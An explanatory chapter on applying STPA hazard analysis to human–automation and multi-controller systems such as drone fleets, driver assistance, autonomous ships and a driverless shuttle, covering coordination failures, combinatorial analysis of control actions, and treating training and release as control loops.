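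### An operator who only approves

An operator who approves a machine's proposals belongs above the machine in the control structure, with "approve" and "deny" as commands and the proposals as feedback. This drawing is correct only if the machine waits for an answer. If it carries out a proposal after 20 seconds of silence, the operator has only a veto, and the machine has an "execute" command of its own that the analyst must examine. The drawing should include a note on what happens when nobody responds.

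*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to an operator who supervises several drones. It cites early studies in which one person could control four or five vehicles directly but supervise about twelve. In its control structure, the operator gives a fleet controller the mission's objectives and constraints. The fleet controller plans a course of action, the operator approves or denies it, and the fleet controller sends tasks to the drones.

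They list three unsafe control actions for the "approve" command, which has no duration. The operator may fail to approve a suitable plan, approve an unsuitable one, or approve a plan so late that it no longer fits the mission.

Even a prompt, careful operator can approve a plan too late. In one scenario, a plan becomes urgent after the operator has received it, and nothing alerts the operator to the change. In another, the fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator can't finish assessing one version before the next replaces it.

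This gets worse as the fleet grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator needs *T* = 30 seconds to assess a plan, each drone triggers a revision at random about once every five minutes, and every revision forces the operator to start again. If revisions arrive at a rate of *r* per second across the fleet, the chance of finishing an assessment without interruption is *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>, and the average time until the operator finishes one is (*e*<sup>*rT*</sup> − 1)/*r*.

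| Drones | Average time between revisions | Chance of 30 seconds without a revision | Average time to finish an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 s | 67% | 37 s |
| 12 | 25 s | 30% | 58 s |
| 24 | 12.5 s | 9% | 125 s |

If the fleet controller instead revised the plan at regular intervals of 25 seconds, the operator would never finish at all.

Johnson and colleagues recommend that the system never reach a state in which constant updates prevent the operator from giving input. One remedy is to freeze each proposal for 30 seconds, but the operator may then approve a plan that is already out of date. This leads to another of their scenarios, in which a plan stops fitting the mission between approval and execution. They do not specify which controller should check that an approved plan is still appropriate. The fleet controller is the natural candidate because it has the most recent data.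 It would then need a command to suspend an approved plan, and the analyst would have to ask when that command could be unsafe.

The published structure has two gaps. Johnson and colleagues mention that an operator may have to override the automation and control drones directly, which could overload the operator, but their diagram shows no command for this. All the operator's feedback also comes through the fleet controller, so if that controller has wrong information about the mission area, its plan may look sensible to an operator who sees the same information.

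The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. The method can therefore generate plenty of material from an abstract model, but these counts do not show how many of the scenarios would cause problems for real operators. *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2021), the lead researcher's thesis, argues that earlier hazard analyses of such systems could not offer recommendations for the early stages of development. Questions such as who may suspend an approved plan are easiest to answer in those stages.

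### Two controllers at one steering wheel

Operators who approve actions and fleet controllers take turns with the automation, but in a car with driver assistance, the person and the automation may steer at the same time. Monkhouse (2022) argues in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that the usual control structure diagram, with a "driver" box at the top, does not reflect this.

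Her alternative divides driving into strategy, manoeuvring and control, much like the strategic, tactical and operational levels of Yang and colleagues. The driver and the automation can both act at each level. For every driving task, the analyst records who does it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe. Each role can belong to the driver, the automation or both.

Monkhouse demonstrates this on a highway assistant that keeps the car in its lane, at a set speed and at a distance from the car ahead. The driver keeps a light hold on the wheel and remains responsible for safety. The driver also has the main responsibility for avoiding obstacles and dealing with a lane that ends, but these tasks use the same steering and braking that the assistant uses. She therefore examines unsafe control actions that arise when two tasks compete, such as the assistant steering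 back to the centre of the lane while the driver steers around an object.

In one of the loss scenarios, a driver sees an object far ahead, feels the wheel move and assumes that the assistant is avoiding the object, when it is only correcting the car's position in the lane. In another, the driver nudges the wheel by accident, the assistant registers this as an override and switches off, and the car drifts out of its lane. Monkhouse derives two requirements from the second scenario. Engineers must specify how strongly and for how long a driver has to steer to cancel the assistant, and the driver must always be able to see whether it is active. The threshold is a compromise, since a high one prevents accidental cancellation but forces the driver to steer against the assistant in an emergency.

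The assistant may also ask the driver to take over when another car cuts in. The driver may be startled, need time to decide whether to brake or change lanes, or miss the request because sunlight has washed out the display.

Monkhouse carried out most of the case studies herself, and one with engineers from the driving-software company Oxbotica. She describes the method as a proof of concept that needs further evaluation. Her three questions are useful even without the rest of the method. For example, when the shuttle passes a van with the remote operator's permission, the planner drives and the operator may monitor it, but responsibility for stopping has to stay on board because of the operator's delay.

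### From a ship's crew to an autonomous ship

An analyst studying a car or a drone can see which person remains, but on an autonomous ship, software takes over the work of an entire crew, and designers may not yet know how its parts will fit together. In *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) therefore derived the ship's control structure from the work of present crews. They assumed that a software controller would replace each human controller and perform the same function.

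The framework has three parts. The first combines published ship concepts with the crew functions in the international convention on seafarers' training to produce a simple hierarchy. At the top, a shore control centre supervises the ship and can take control of it. Below that, a "virtual captain" monitors functions such as navigation. The hierarchy has no links between functions because designers had been developing each system separately.

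The second part places the ship within the organisations that govern shipping, using a code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that sets out the duties of its member states. The IMO is at the top. Below it, a country can act as a port state, a coastal state or a flag state, which is responsible for ships registered there. Chaal and colleagues put the shore control centre under all three, with the flag state acting through the shipping company, because nobody yet knew which administration would provide remote operation. Three authorities could therefore give one control centre incompatible instructions, which is an unsolved problem. Chaal and colleagues suggest that the centre may need a single controller that applies one standard for remote operation.

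For the third part, the researchers held a session with two captains, a chief mate, a deck officer and an engineer officer, who had between five and twenty years at sea. For each function, they asked what information the person needs and where it comes from, what actions follow and who or what receives them, and what else could change the decision. They applied this method to a cargo ship navigating the open sea, with a shore operator who handles administration and steps in when there is an emergency or a situation becomes too complicated.

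The seafarers added two boxes that the earlier structure lacked. One checks that a new path chosen to avoid a collision would not run the ship aground. The other controls the lights, because crews use certain combinations of lights to tell other ships what their own ship is doing.

Their answers also changed the arrows in the model. Officers assess the risk of collision with an object, and may change course, before they have identified it, so Chaal and colleagues send data on detected objects straight to the collision-avoidance function. Because officers return to the planned route after avoiding a ship, the model also gives the steering system one mode for following the route and another for avoiding a collision.

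When keeping a lookout near the coast, officers rely mainly on the electronic chart and use binoculars to check it. They rely more on radar farther out and at night, and visibility also affects which equipment they use. The researchers added visibility and a day or night mode as inputs to the functions that detect and identify objects. If a learned component performs these functions, engineers can test whether it makes the same shifts between equipment, for example whether it gives radar more weight after dark.

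The questionnaire asked about feedback and other inputs separately, but the seafarers saw no real difference between them. Chaal and colleagues therefore recommend merging the two in interviews and separating them later, during the hazard analysis. They have not validated the resulting control structures, and they did not fully work out what information navigation needs from other systems, such as those that monitor the engine and the ship's stability.

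### Tasks that have no box

Chaal and colleagues point out that designers of crewed ships can leave many safety requirements unwritten because they rely on the crew's abilities. When the crew is removed, a task that nobody recorded has no controller, and the later steps of STPA do not analyse it, although the diagram can still look complete.

The shuttle has this problem too. A bus driver waits until a passenger with a walking stick has sat down before pulling away. None of the shuttle's controllers has this responsibility, because the analysis started from a hazard to people outside. An analyst who watched a driver at work could add the hazard that a passenger falls when the shuttle moves off. The planner's process model would then have to show that everyone aboard is seated or holding on before the shuttle moves off, but the planner receives no feedback about the cabin.

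Interviews alone may not reveal such tasks. The seafarers answered questions about named functions, so they could easily have left out habits that fall outside those functions, and experienced people often do things without noticing. Watching whole shifts and reading near-miss reports can fill some of the gaps.

Automation also creates work that no crew has done, which further limits the assumption that software replaces people one for one. Seafarers can explain when they call the captain to the bridge, but they have no experience of handing a ship over to someone ashore who was watching a different ship a moment ago. The analyst therefore has to derive that task from the hazards.

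## Coordination between several controllers

A task can also go undone when two controllers could do it, because each leaves it to the other. An engineer who examines the controllers one at a time may miss this, since each can carry out its own responsibilities and still interact badly with the others. The driverless shuttle contains four basic ways of connecting controllers, each with a typical hazard.

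### Four layouts

The planner and the emergency-braking supervisor are *parallel controllers* because both command the same vehicle. Parallel controllers may send conflicting commands, or each may fail to act because the other normally does. A priority rule can settle some conflicts. For example, the shuttle's brakes follow the stronger of two braking commands, but the engineers have no rule yet for when one controller brakes while the other steers.

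A *chain of command* runs from the fleet operator through the remote operator and the planner to the vehicle. The usual hazards are delay and lost detail. Suppose a water main bursts and the fleet operator wants to stop a shuttle before it reaches the flooded street. If writing, reading and passing on the order takes 45 seconds, a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 250 metres in that time. The reason for the order may also get lost on the way down. A remote operator who reads only "stop before Mill Street" could stop the shuttle and then approve a detour through a side street that is also flooded. Reports sent up the chain can lose detail in the same way.

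A controller can also *bypass* a level. The fleet operator sends routes and speed limits directly to the planner because this is faster than going through the remote operator. But the remote operator may then have an outdated mental model and direct a shuttle down a street that the fleet operator has just closed. The planner may also receive conflicting commands from the two operators. Sending the remote operator a copy of every direct command keeps the mental model current, but resolving conflicts requires a rule about whose command takes priority.

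*Lateral coordination* is exchange between controllers when neither has authority over the other, as when the supervisor notifies the planner that it has intervened. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives a more demanding example, the coordination between the collision-avoidance systems of two aircraft. Its control structure has air traffic controllers at the top, the two systems side by side below them, and each aircraft's flight crew below its own system. If both aircraft climb, they may still collide, so the two systems have to choose compatible manoeuvres, but neither can order the other to descend. The typical hazard of lateral coordination is that nobody can settle a disagreement in time. Cooperative driving, in which road vehicles exchange messages to coordinate their movements, raises similar problems, which *Applying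 systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) analyses using STPA.

### Coordination as a cause of unsafe commands

Ordinary STPA covers information from other controllers but gives analysts little help in working out how coordination goes wrong. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), Kip Johnson argues that when controllers' decisions depend on one another, safety results partly from how well they coordinate. His method, STPA-Coordination, adds steps to STPA for examining how coordination can lead to unsafe control, using four cases of flawed coordination and nine *coordination elements*.

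*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that coordination is more than communication. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road coordinate without exchanging a message, while two people in constant radio contact can fail to coordinate if each assumes that the other is watching the fuel.

The nine elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. On the shuttle, each of these could fail in a different way:

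| Element | What the controllers need | What could go wrong on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agreement about who decides what | The supervisor releases the brakes after an emergency stop, and the planner drives off although the remote operator was supposed to decide |
| Communication | Messages that arrive in time and in a usable form | The notice of an emergency stop reaches the planner late, and the planner keeps planning for a moving shuttle |
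| Feedback | Information about what the other controller has done | The remote operator sends "take another route" and never learns that the planner has rejected it |
| Predictability | The ability to anticipate the other controller | The remote operator expects the planner to wait for cyclists, as it usually does, and it pulls out in front of one |
| Common understanding | The same meaning for shared terms and a consistent picture of the situation | "Path" means a straight strip to the supervisor and a curve to the planner |

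In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst can use the elements as prompts to explain an unsafe control action. Suppose the shuttle is turning a corner with a person standing in its path, and the supervisor does not brake even though it and its distance sensor both work. When asking about common understanding, the analyst finds that the planner and the supervisor define "path" differently, so the person is on the planner's curve but outside the supervisor's straight strip. When asking about communication, the analyst finds a different scenario, in which the design includes a message about the turn but it arrives after the turn has begun.

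It is safer for the supervisor to work out the path from the angle of the wheels than to receive the planned trajectory from the planner, because if that trajectory is wrong or out of date, the supervisor will check the wrong piece of road. However, the wheel angle gives the supervisor less warning of a turn. An analyst who looked only for a missing message might have recommended sending the trajectory, which would have made the supervisor less independent.

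Kip Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with an official hazard analysis of integrating uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations. He also adapted CAST, a method that uses STAMP to investigate accidents, and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile battery in the Iraq war. He reports that his analyses identified hazardous scenarios, accident influences and recommendations beyond those in the official work, and he considers the results promising. Johnson both devised the method and carried out the analyses, so they do not show how much another analyst would find with it.

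### Use in aircraft and drone teams

Pennington and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a *loyal wingman*, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter. Building the model in software took 54 hours. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues later extended the method to teams of humans and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), which appeared in a 2026 volume of *Safety Science*.

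That article is one of the starting points for a study of drone operators by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a five-day course for operators of Valkyrie, a system of several drones. Trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying real drones. They managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The *mission operator* gives the drones tasks and examines what they find, while the *vehicle operator* handles launch, landing and batteries.

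The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They discuss two sessions from 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. In both sessions, the trainees followed the syllabus and operating guidelines, so rule-breaking alone cannot explain the coordination problems that the researchers describe.

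Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a remark from a colleague, particularly when they were switching roles, which delayed tasks and led to mismatched expectations. The confusion is understandable because the same person on the same radio might have authority over a decision at one moment and not the next. Stensrud and colleagues give "Drone 2 low battery" as an example of information the vehicle operator passes to the mission operator, and "Track vehicle" as a command from the mission operator to a drone. A message such as "Drone 2 should come back" could be either information or a command. An analyst can show the difference with separate arrows, but the operators need wording or a screen display that makes it clear.

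Alerts such as "new detection" worked but sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed other cues or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the system would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task. A single hazard often involved several coordination elements. For example, an operator who is unsure whether a drone will continue its task cannot tell whether a new order is necessary.

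To address these problems, Stensrud and colleagues propose an interface that shows task status and each person's authority more clearly, training with adversaries that change their behaviour, and stronger fail-safe functions. They conclude that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" predictability and clarity about authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. They also say the analysis is more complete than an ad hoc review could be, but they don't compare the two. The observations are still useful evidence of where coordination fails, because they come from people flying real drones.

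### Seven dimensions and nine dynamics

STPA-Coordination gives the analyst elements to check for a group of controllers. Kopeikin and colleagues begin a step earlier, with a seven-dimension classification of how the controllers interact. The table shows how the dimensions apply to the shuttle's planner and supervisor, and to an encounter with another company's driverless car in a narrow street.

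| Dimension | Possible values | Planner and supervisor | Shuttle and another company's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Human–human, human–machine, machine–machine | Machine–machine | Machine–machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, mixed | Peer | Peer |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Global, since a direct link joins the pair | Disconnected |
| Information exchange | Active messaging, passive observation, none (prediction only) | Active, from the supervisor to the planner | Passive observation |
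| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed | Ad hoc where traffic rules leave the order open |
| Developmental origins | Co-designed, meet in the field | Co-designed | Meet in the field |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative | Mixed, since both avoid collisions but each saves time by going first |

The classification limits the available remedies. The shuttle's engineers can change the message between the planner and the supervisor, but they can't make another company's car send one. In the narrow street, the planner has to infer from the car's movements whether it is giving way. Both vehicles may wait, so that neither gets through, or both may interpret a pause as permission to go and meet partway along the street.

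Kopeikin and colleagues also name nine *collaborative dynamics*, which are ways in which controllers act together or change their relationship. Applied to the examples so far, they mean roughly the following:

- *Lateral coordination*: controllers without authority over each other adjust to each other, as two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems do.
- *Mutually closing control loops*: controllers complete a feedback loop together. For example, the remote operator checks the street while the planner drives.
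- *Cognitive alignment*: controllers keep their process models consistent, so that "path" means the same thing to both.
- *Shared authority*: more than one controller can command the same function, as with the shuttle's brakes.
- *Transfer of authority*: one controller hands a decision to another, for example when the shuttle stops at roadworks and the remote operator takes over the decision to proceed.
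- *Dynamic authority*: the commands a controller may give change during operation, as when trainees switch between the roles of mission operator and vehicle operator.
- *Dynamic hierarchy*: the controllers' positions change, for example when a wingman takes over from the leader of a formation.
- *Dynamic membership*: controllers or vehicles join or leave the group.
- *Dynamic connectivity*: links between controllers appear and disappear, for example when a drone flies behind a hill.

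Most control structure diagrams show one arrangement, but five of these dynamics, from transfer of authority to dynamic connectivity, change the arrangement. An analyst therefore has to draw a separate diagram for each arrangement or add notes about what can change. The transitions also need attention, because a system that is safe before and after a handover can still have nobody in charge during it.

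To demonstrate the framework, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. They separated interactions between humans from those that included machines, and systems already in use from those still in development. The examples range from formation flying and drone light shows to ground staff who assist an airliner with a single pilot. Systems still in development had more of the nine dynamics per interaction than those already in use. The planned human–machine systems were closer to human teams than the existing ones on some of the seven structural dimensions, but the existing ones were closer on others.

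The researchers warn that the sample does not represent all systems. It could also exaggerate the trend, because people who propose a new system tend to describe its most ambitious form, and a manufacturer may remove some of the interactions before the system goes into service. But the sample shows that designers want machines to share and exchange authority as members of a human team do, and hazard analysis has to cover this before such aircraft fly.

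### STPA-Teaming

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) turned this framework into a hazard analysis method, STPA-Teaming, which changes the last three steps of STPA. In the second step, the analyst includes the nine dynamics in the control structure. In the third, the analyst looks for *unsafe combinations of control actions* by several controllers, as well as individual unsafe commands. In the fourth, the analyst uses the dynamics to explain how those combinations could arise.

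Kopeikin's case study was a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Analysts had studied such teams with STPA before, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* mentions several research programmes in which a human led the flight. Kopeikin reports that STPA-Teaming found causal factors related to the collaborative dynamics that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

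This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system is likely to find something the first one missed, whatever the method. A stronger test would give two teams the same description and the same amount of time, let only one use the extension, and count what each team missed.

Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applies STPA and STPA-Teaming to a proposed laser link between aircraft. The link needs precise pointing and a clear line of sight, and the atmosphere can weaken it, so the aircraft have to coordinate closely to establish and maintain it. Bishop found scenarios in which the link is lost because of flawed coordination, as well as scenarios that involve a failed component or a single controller's unsafe behaviour. The loss in this case is a failed mission, so the method applies to more than collisions.

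### Counting combinations

Suppose two controllers, *c*₁ and *c*₂, can each give two commands, *u*₁ and *u*₂. For each controller and command there are two possibilities: the controller gives the command or withholds it. That makes four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Kopeikin and colleagues list them in a table like this one:

| Combination | *c*₁ gives *u*₁ | *c*₁ gives *u*₂ | *c*₂ gives *u*₁ | *c*₂ gives *u*₂ |
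|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For each row, the analyst asks in what context the combination would lead to a hazard. The first row is a gap if the situation requires any of the commands. The last row contains overlaps, since both controllers give both commands. Analysts use Kopeikin's procedure to look for gaps, overlaps, faulty transfers and mismatches in authority.

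If each of *n* controllers can give or withhold each of *m* commands, there are 2<sup>*nm*</sup> possible combinations. Three controllers with three commands each have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and four with four have 65,536. Each combination may also be safe in one context and unsafe in another, so there are too many cases to examine by hand.

Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on *abstraction* to manage this growth and automate part of the search. The analysis starts with what the team does as a whole and distinguishes between its members only where the difference matters. For three controllers and three commands, the analyst could record only whether none, one or several of the controllers give each command, which reduces the 512 combinations to 3³ = 27. If the situation requires braking and nobody brakes, the result is unsafe whatever happens with the other two commands, so this one judgement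 covers 64 of the original 512 combinations.

The shortcut is more reliable for finding dangers than for ruling them out. The abstract row "One controller brakes" covers three detailed cases, one for each controller, and is safe only if all three are. On the shuttle, the result depends heavily on whether the supervisor or the much slower remote operator brakes. The analyst has to split an abstract row whenever its detailed cases could have different results.

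Whether controllers give or withhold commands covers only the first two of STPA's four types. The other two concern timing, so Kopeikin and colleagues also compare when commands start and end. If *c*₁ gives *u*₁ and *c*₂ gives *u*₂, there are two events for each command, its start *S* and its end *E*. Pairing an event from one controller with an event from the other gives four pairs, and each pair can occur in either order, for a total of eight orderings:

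| Events compared | *c*₁ first | *c*₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| Both starts | *S*(*u*₁) before *S*(*u*₂) | *S*(*u*₂) before *S*(*u*₁) |
| Start of *u*₁, end of *u*₂ | *S*(*u*₁) before *E*(*u*₂) | *E*(*u*₂) before *S*(*u*₁) |
| End of *u*₁, start of *u*₂ | *E*(*u*₁) before *S*(*u*₂) | *S*(*u*₂) before *E*(*u*₁) |
| Both ends | *E*(*u*₁) before *E*(*u*₂) | *E*(*u*₂) before *E*(*u*₁) |

These statements are about pairs of events, so several can be true at once. Without ties, any sequence of the four events satisfies exactly four of the eight statements. Because each command must start before it ends, only six complete sequences are possible.

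### The planner and the supervisor together

Consider a new situation for the shuttle. It is travelling at 20 km/h, and a person is standing still in its lane, 20 metres ahead. A car in the oncoming lane will arrive in seven seconds. The planner can brake gently to a stop, which takes 15.8 metres, or it can pass the person by steering into the oncoming lane and back. Passing takes about 30 metres, or 5.4 seconds at a steady speed. The supervisor can only brake hard. Three commands give 2³ = 8 combinations:

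| Planner slows | Planner passes | Supervisor brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The shuttle hits the person |
| No | No | Yes | It stops in its own lane, short of the person |
| Yes | No | No | It stops in its own lane, short of the person |
| Yes | No | Yes | It stops in its own lane, short of the person |
| No | Yes | No | It passes and returns to its lane before the car arrives |
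| No | Yes | Yes | It stops in the oncoming lane |
| Yes | Yes | No | It stops in the oncoming lane |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It stops in the oncoming lane |

Each command is safe alone, but passing is unsafe when combined with either kind of braking. The planner can avoid stopping in the oncoming lane because it chooses path and speed together. Passing combined with emergency braking is harder to prevent because the commands come from two controllers, both of which may be working as designed. As the shuttle begins to swing out, the person is still straight ahead, so the supervisor brakes and the shuttle stops in front of the approaching car. The priority rule for the brakes doesn't prevent this because it only compares two braking commands.

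An analyst using ordinary STPA could find this danger by asking whether emergency braking is ever unsafe and thinking of a shuttle in the wrong lane. The table's advantage is that the analyst has to consider the combination even if no one thinks of the wrong lane.

The combination is dangerous when the supervisor starts to brake while the planner is passing. If braking starts before the pass, the shuttle stops in its own lane, and if it starts after the pass, the shuttle is already back in that lane. Describing the dangerous case takes two of the eight orderings, so an analyst who considers each ordering separately should also ask which of them could be true together.

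A hazard can also arise when the supervisor brakes, the person walks away, the supervisor releases the brakes, and the planner then starts to pass. If the planner resumes the trajectory it chose before the stop, the seven seconds will have run out. The planner must therefore check the oncoming lane again after every emergency stop. The supervisor's notice of the stop triggers this check, so the analyst can determine how late the notice may arrive.

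The planner could prevent the stop in the oncoming lane by switching the supervisor off while the shuttle passes, but this would remove the protection just when the shuttle is closest to a person. A better requirement is that the planner must not begin to pass unless it can do so without triggering the supervisor. The planner would have to start steering earlier and leave a wider gap, or else wait behind the person, but the supervisor would stay independent.

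### When a partner is a learned controller

This solution works because the supervisor follows a written rule. Its engineers can state how far ahead and to the side it checks and when it brakes, and the planner's developers can build these limits into the planner's tests. Nobody can give the supervisor's engineers a similar rule for the learned planner, so they can study how it behaved in many scenes but can't look up how it will behave in a new one.

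The planner's trajectory shows part of what the shuttle is about to do, but it doesn't include the reason, and the planner soon replaces it. If the shuttle slows beside a side street, the remote operator can't tell whether it is giving way to a car or preparing to turn. A human colleague in a control room or cockpit could explain what they were doing.

*Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024), a presentation from SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, predicts that most accidents and mission failures will come from a human or machine misinterpreting information, which then leads to errors in transferring control or authority. It considers intent, rules and authority, among other things, open to subjective interpretation. The prediction is an argument for modelling these exchanges rather than a count of accidents, but the confusion between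 orders and remarks in the Norwegian drone course is an example of the problem.

Developers could train the planner to send a label such as "giving way" or "passing" with each trajectory. The label would help the remote operator only if it matched what the shuttle then did. A network can produce a plausible label that contradicts its trajectory, so the label needs its own tests. The analyst should draw the label as feedback to the remote operator and ask what the operator would do if it were wrong, missing or late.

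Retraining a learned controller can also disrupt its coordination with another controller, even when both pass their own tests. Suppose a shuttle must stay at least one metre from people, and its supervisor brakes whenever someone is within 1.2 metres of its side while it is moving. The current planner keeps the shuttle 1.5 metres from people as it passes them, so the supervisor never brakes. The developers then retrain the planner to save time, and the new version passes people at 1.1 metres. The planner still passes its test because it keeps the minimum distance, and the unchanged supervisor passes its test too. On the road, however, the supervisor now brakes each time the shuttle passes someone, and the shuttle stops in the oncoming lane.

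The engineers can prevent this by recording what each controller relies on the other to do. Here, the planner's requirements should include keeping more than 1.2 metres from people so that it does not trigger the supervisor, even though avoiding the hazard requires only one metre. The engineers also need to test both controllers together, because separate tests would not reveal the change. People who work with the planner need to be told when retraining changes its behaviour. A remote operator may have learned over several months that the shuttle always waits for cyclists, and retraining can suddenly make that mental model wrong.

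A planner trained with the supervisor switched on may not learn to brake for itself. If the supervisor nearly always stops the simulated shuttle before it gets too close to anyone, the planner rarely loses reward points for failing to brake. The shuttle would then appear to have two layers of protection while depending mostly on the supervisor. To reduce this risk, developers can penalize the planner every time the supervisor intervenes, or switch the supervisor off for part of the training.

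*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) deals with a harder version of the problem, in which a system changes its behaviour while running. Developers who retrain a planner between journeys at least have time to test it with the supervisor before passengers board.

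## Training, updates and network layers as parts of the structure

The shuttle's control structure has the fleet operator at the top and leaves out the developers and whoever decides to retrain the planner. A learned controller's behavior depends on its training data, the reward its developers chose and the tests they accepted before releasing it, but a model of the shuttle in operation includes none of these.

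### Causes outside the operating system

When the detector misses the woman in the dark coat, an analyst with only the operational model can trace the planner's unsafe trajectory back to the object list but no further. The developers may have collected nearly all their images in daylight. The people who labelled the images may have overlooked dark figures themselves, so that training taught the detector to treat them as background. Or the developers may have released a new version because it did better on average, as in this invented test:

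| People in the test images | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in dark clothes at dusk | 10 | 30 |
| 9,900 others | 90 | 60 |
| All 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 90 (0.9%) |

If the rule is to release any version that misses fewer people overall than the last one, the developers will release this version, even though it misses three times as many people in dark clothes at dusk.

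*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon) analyses a warning system under development in the Netherlands that is meant to predict sepsis in premature babies before a doctor suspects it. One hazard it lists is that the training data include clinical features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An extra blood test could be such a feature. A model that learned to recognise it would do well on old records, but on the ward it would give no warning until the doctor had ordered the test.

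### Development as a slower loop

An analyst can draw development as a control loop around the operating shuttle. Developers select data, set objectives and release versions, and test results, logs and incident reports return to them. For the shuttle, the extra rows might look like this:

| Controller | Control actions | What it must believe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Collect, select and label images | Which people, places and weather the data cover | Counts by category; label checks; reports of misses |
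| Training team | Set the reward and loss function; train | Whether the network makes the distinctions it needs | Results of a separate test for each distinction |
| Release manager | Release a version; withdraw a version | How the new version differs; whether it works with the supervisor | Joint tests; trial runs; incident reports |
| Manufacturer | Set deadlines, budgets and criteria for release | Whether the teams have enough time and evidence | Safety reviews; lists of unsolved problems |
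| Regulator | Approve, restrict or recall shuttles | Whether the shuttles on the road match the ones it approved | Safety documents; incident reports |

The manufacturer is above its three teams, and the regulator is above both the manufacturer and the fleet operator. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also treats teams as possible controllers, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* includes government regulation.

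"Release version" is an unusual command because it replaces the planner's control algorithm instead of telling the planner where to drive. The four types of unsafe control action still apply:

| Type | "Release version" |
|---|---|
| The release manager does not give the command | A version that detects people in dark clothes stays on the developers' computers |
| The release manager gives the command | The new planner passes people so closely that it triggers the supervisor |
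| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The new planner arrives before the new detector whose object list it needs |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The installation stops halfway through the fleet, or a trial version stays in service after the trial |

The planner's loop takes a tenth of a second, while the development loop takes weeks. Suppose 50 shuttles each meet one person in dark clothes near their path every week. If incident reports take two weeks to reach the developers, and retraining and testing take another four, the fleet will meet 300 such people before the improved detector arrives. If reports took one day and restoring the previous version took another, the fleet would meet about 14. The release manager therefore needs a fast command to restore the previous version as well as the slower one to release a new version. The fleet operator should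 receive the same reports, because it can withdraw shuttles before anyone knows the cause.

The detector's own log can't supply those reports because it contains only the objects the detector found. The developers need a record from another source, such as a list of every emergency stop for an object the detector missed.

Senczyszyn and colleagues turn the return path of this loop into a procedure for reinforcement learning. They trained one network to fly a simulated delivery drone and used experiments, not a control structure, to look for unsafe behaviour. Because they could not usefully divide the network, they divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then flew the drone past an obstacle in increasing wind.

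| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In response, they added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report whether the retrained drone flew better.

The researchers consider the original drone safe in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s, but it violated their own safety constraint even without wind. It was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and it came closer than that to a single tree. In a worst-case method, this is a hazard whether or not the drone hits the tree. They also flew the windless case only 20 times, and a drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The researchers had recorded the distances, so the flaw was in the rule for approving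 the drone, not in a lack of feedback. An analyst can find this flaw only if the control structure includes approval as somebody's command.

### Hazard analysis of a development team

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon draw such structures for real projects. Their method, PHASE, adapts STPA to AI systems and sets the boundary of the analysis around a process, such as collecting data, instead of around the model. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier study, examined how STPA and FMEA could find social and ethical risks throughout the development of text-to-image systems.

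The sepsis project was split into three analyses. The first covers data collection and processing, and its controllers are a collection team, a hospital database manager and a processing team. The second covers choosing, tuning and simulating the model, and the third covers doctors' use of it. The first analysis has nine unsafe control actions and the others have twelve each, so a control structure that covered only the ward would miss 21 of the 33. One of those 21 is badly balancing the training data between babies with and without sepsis.

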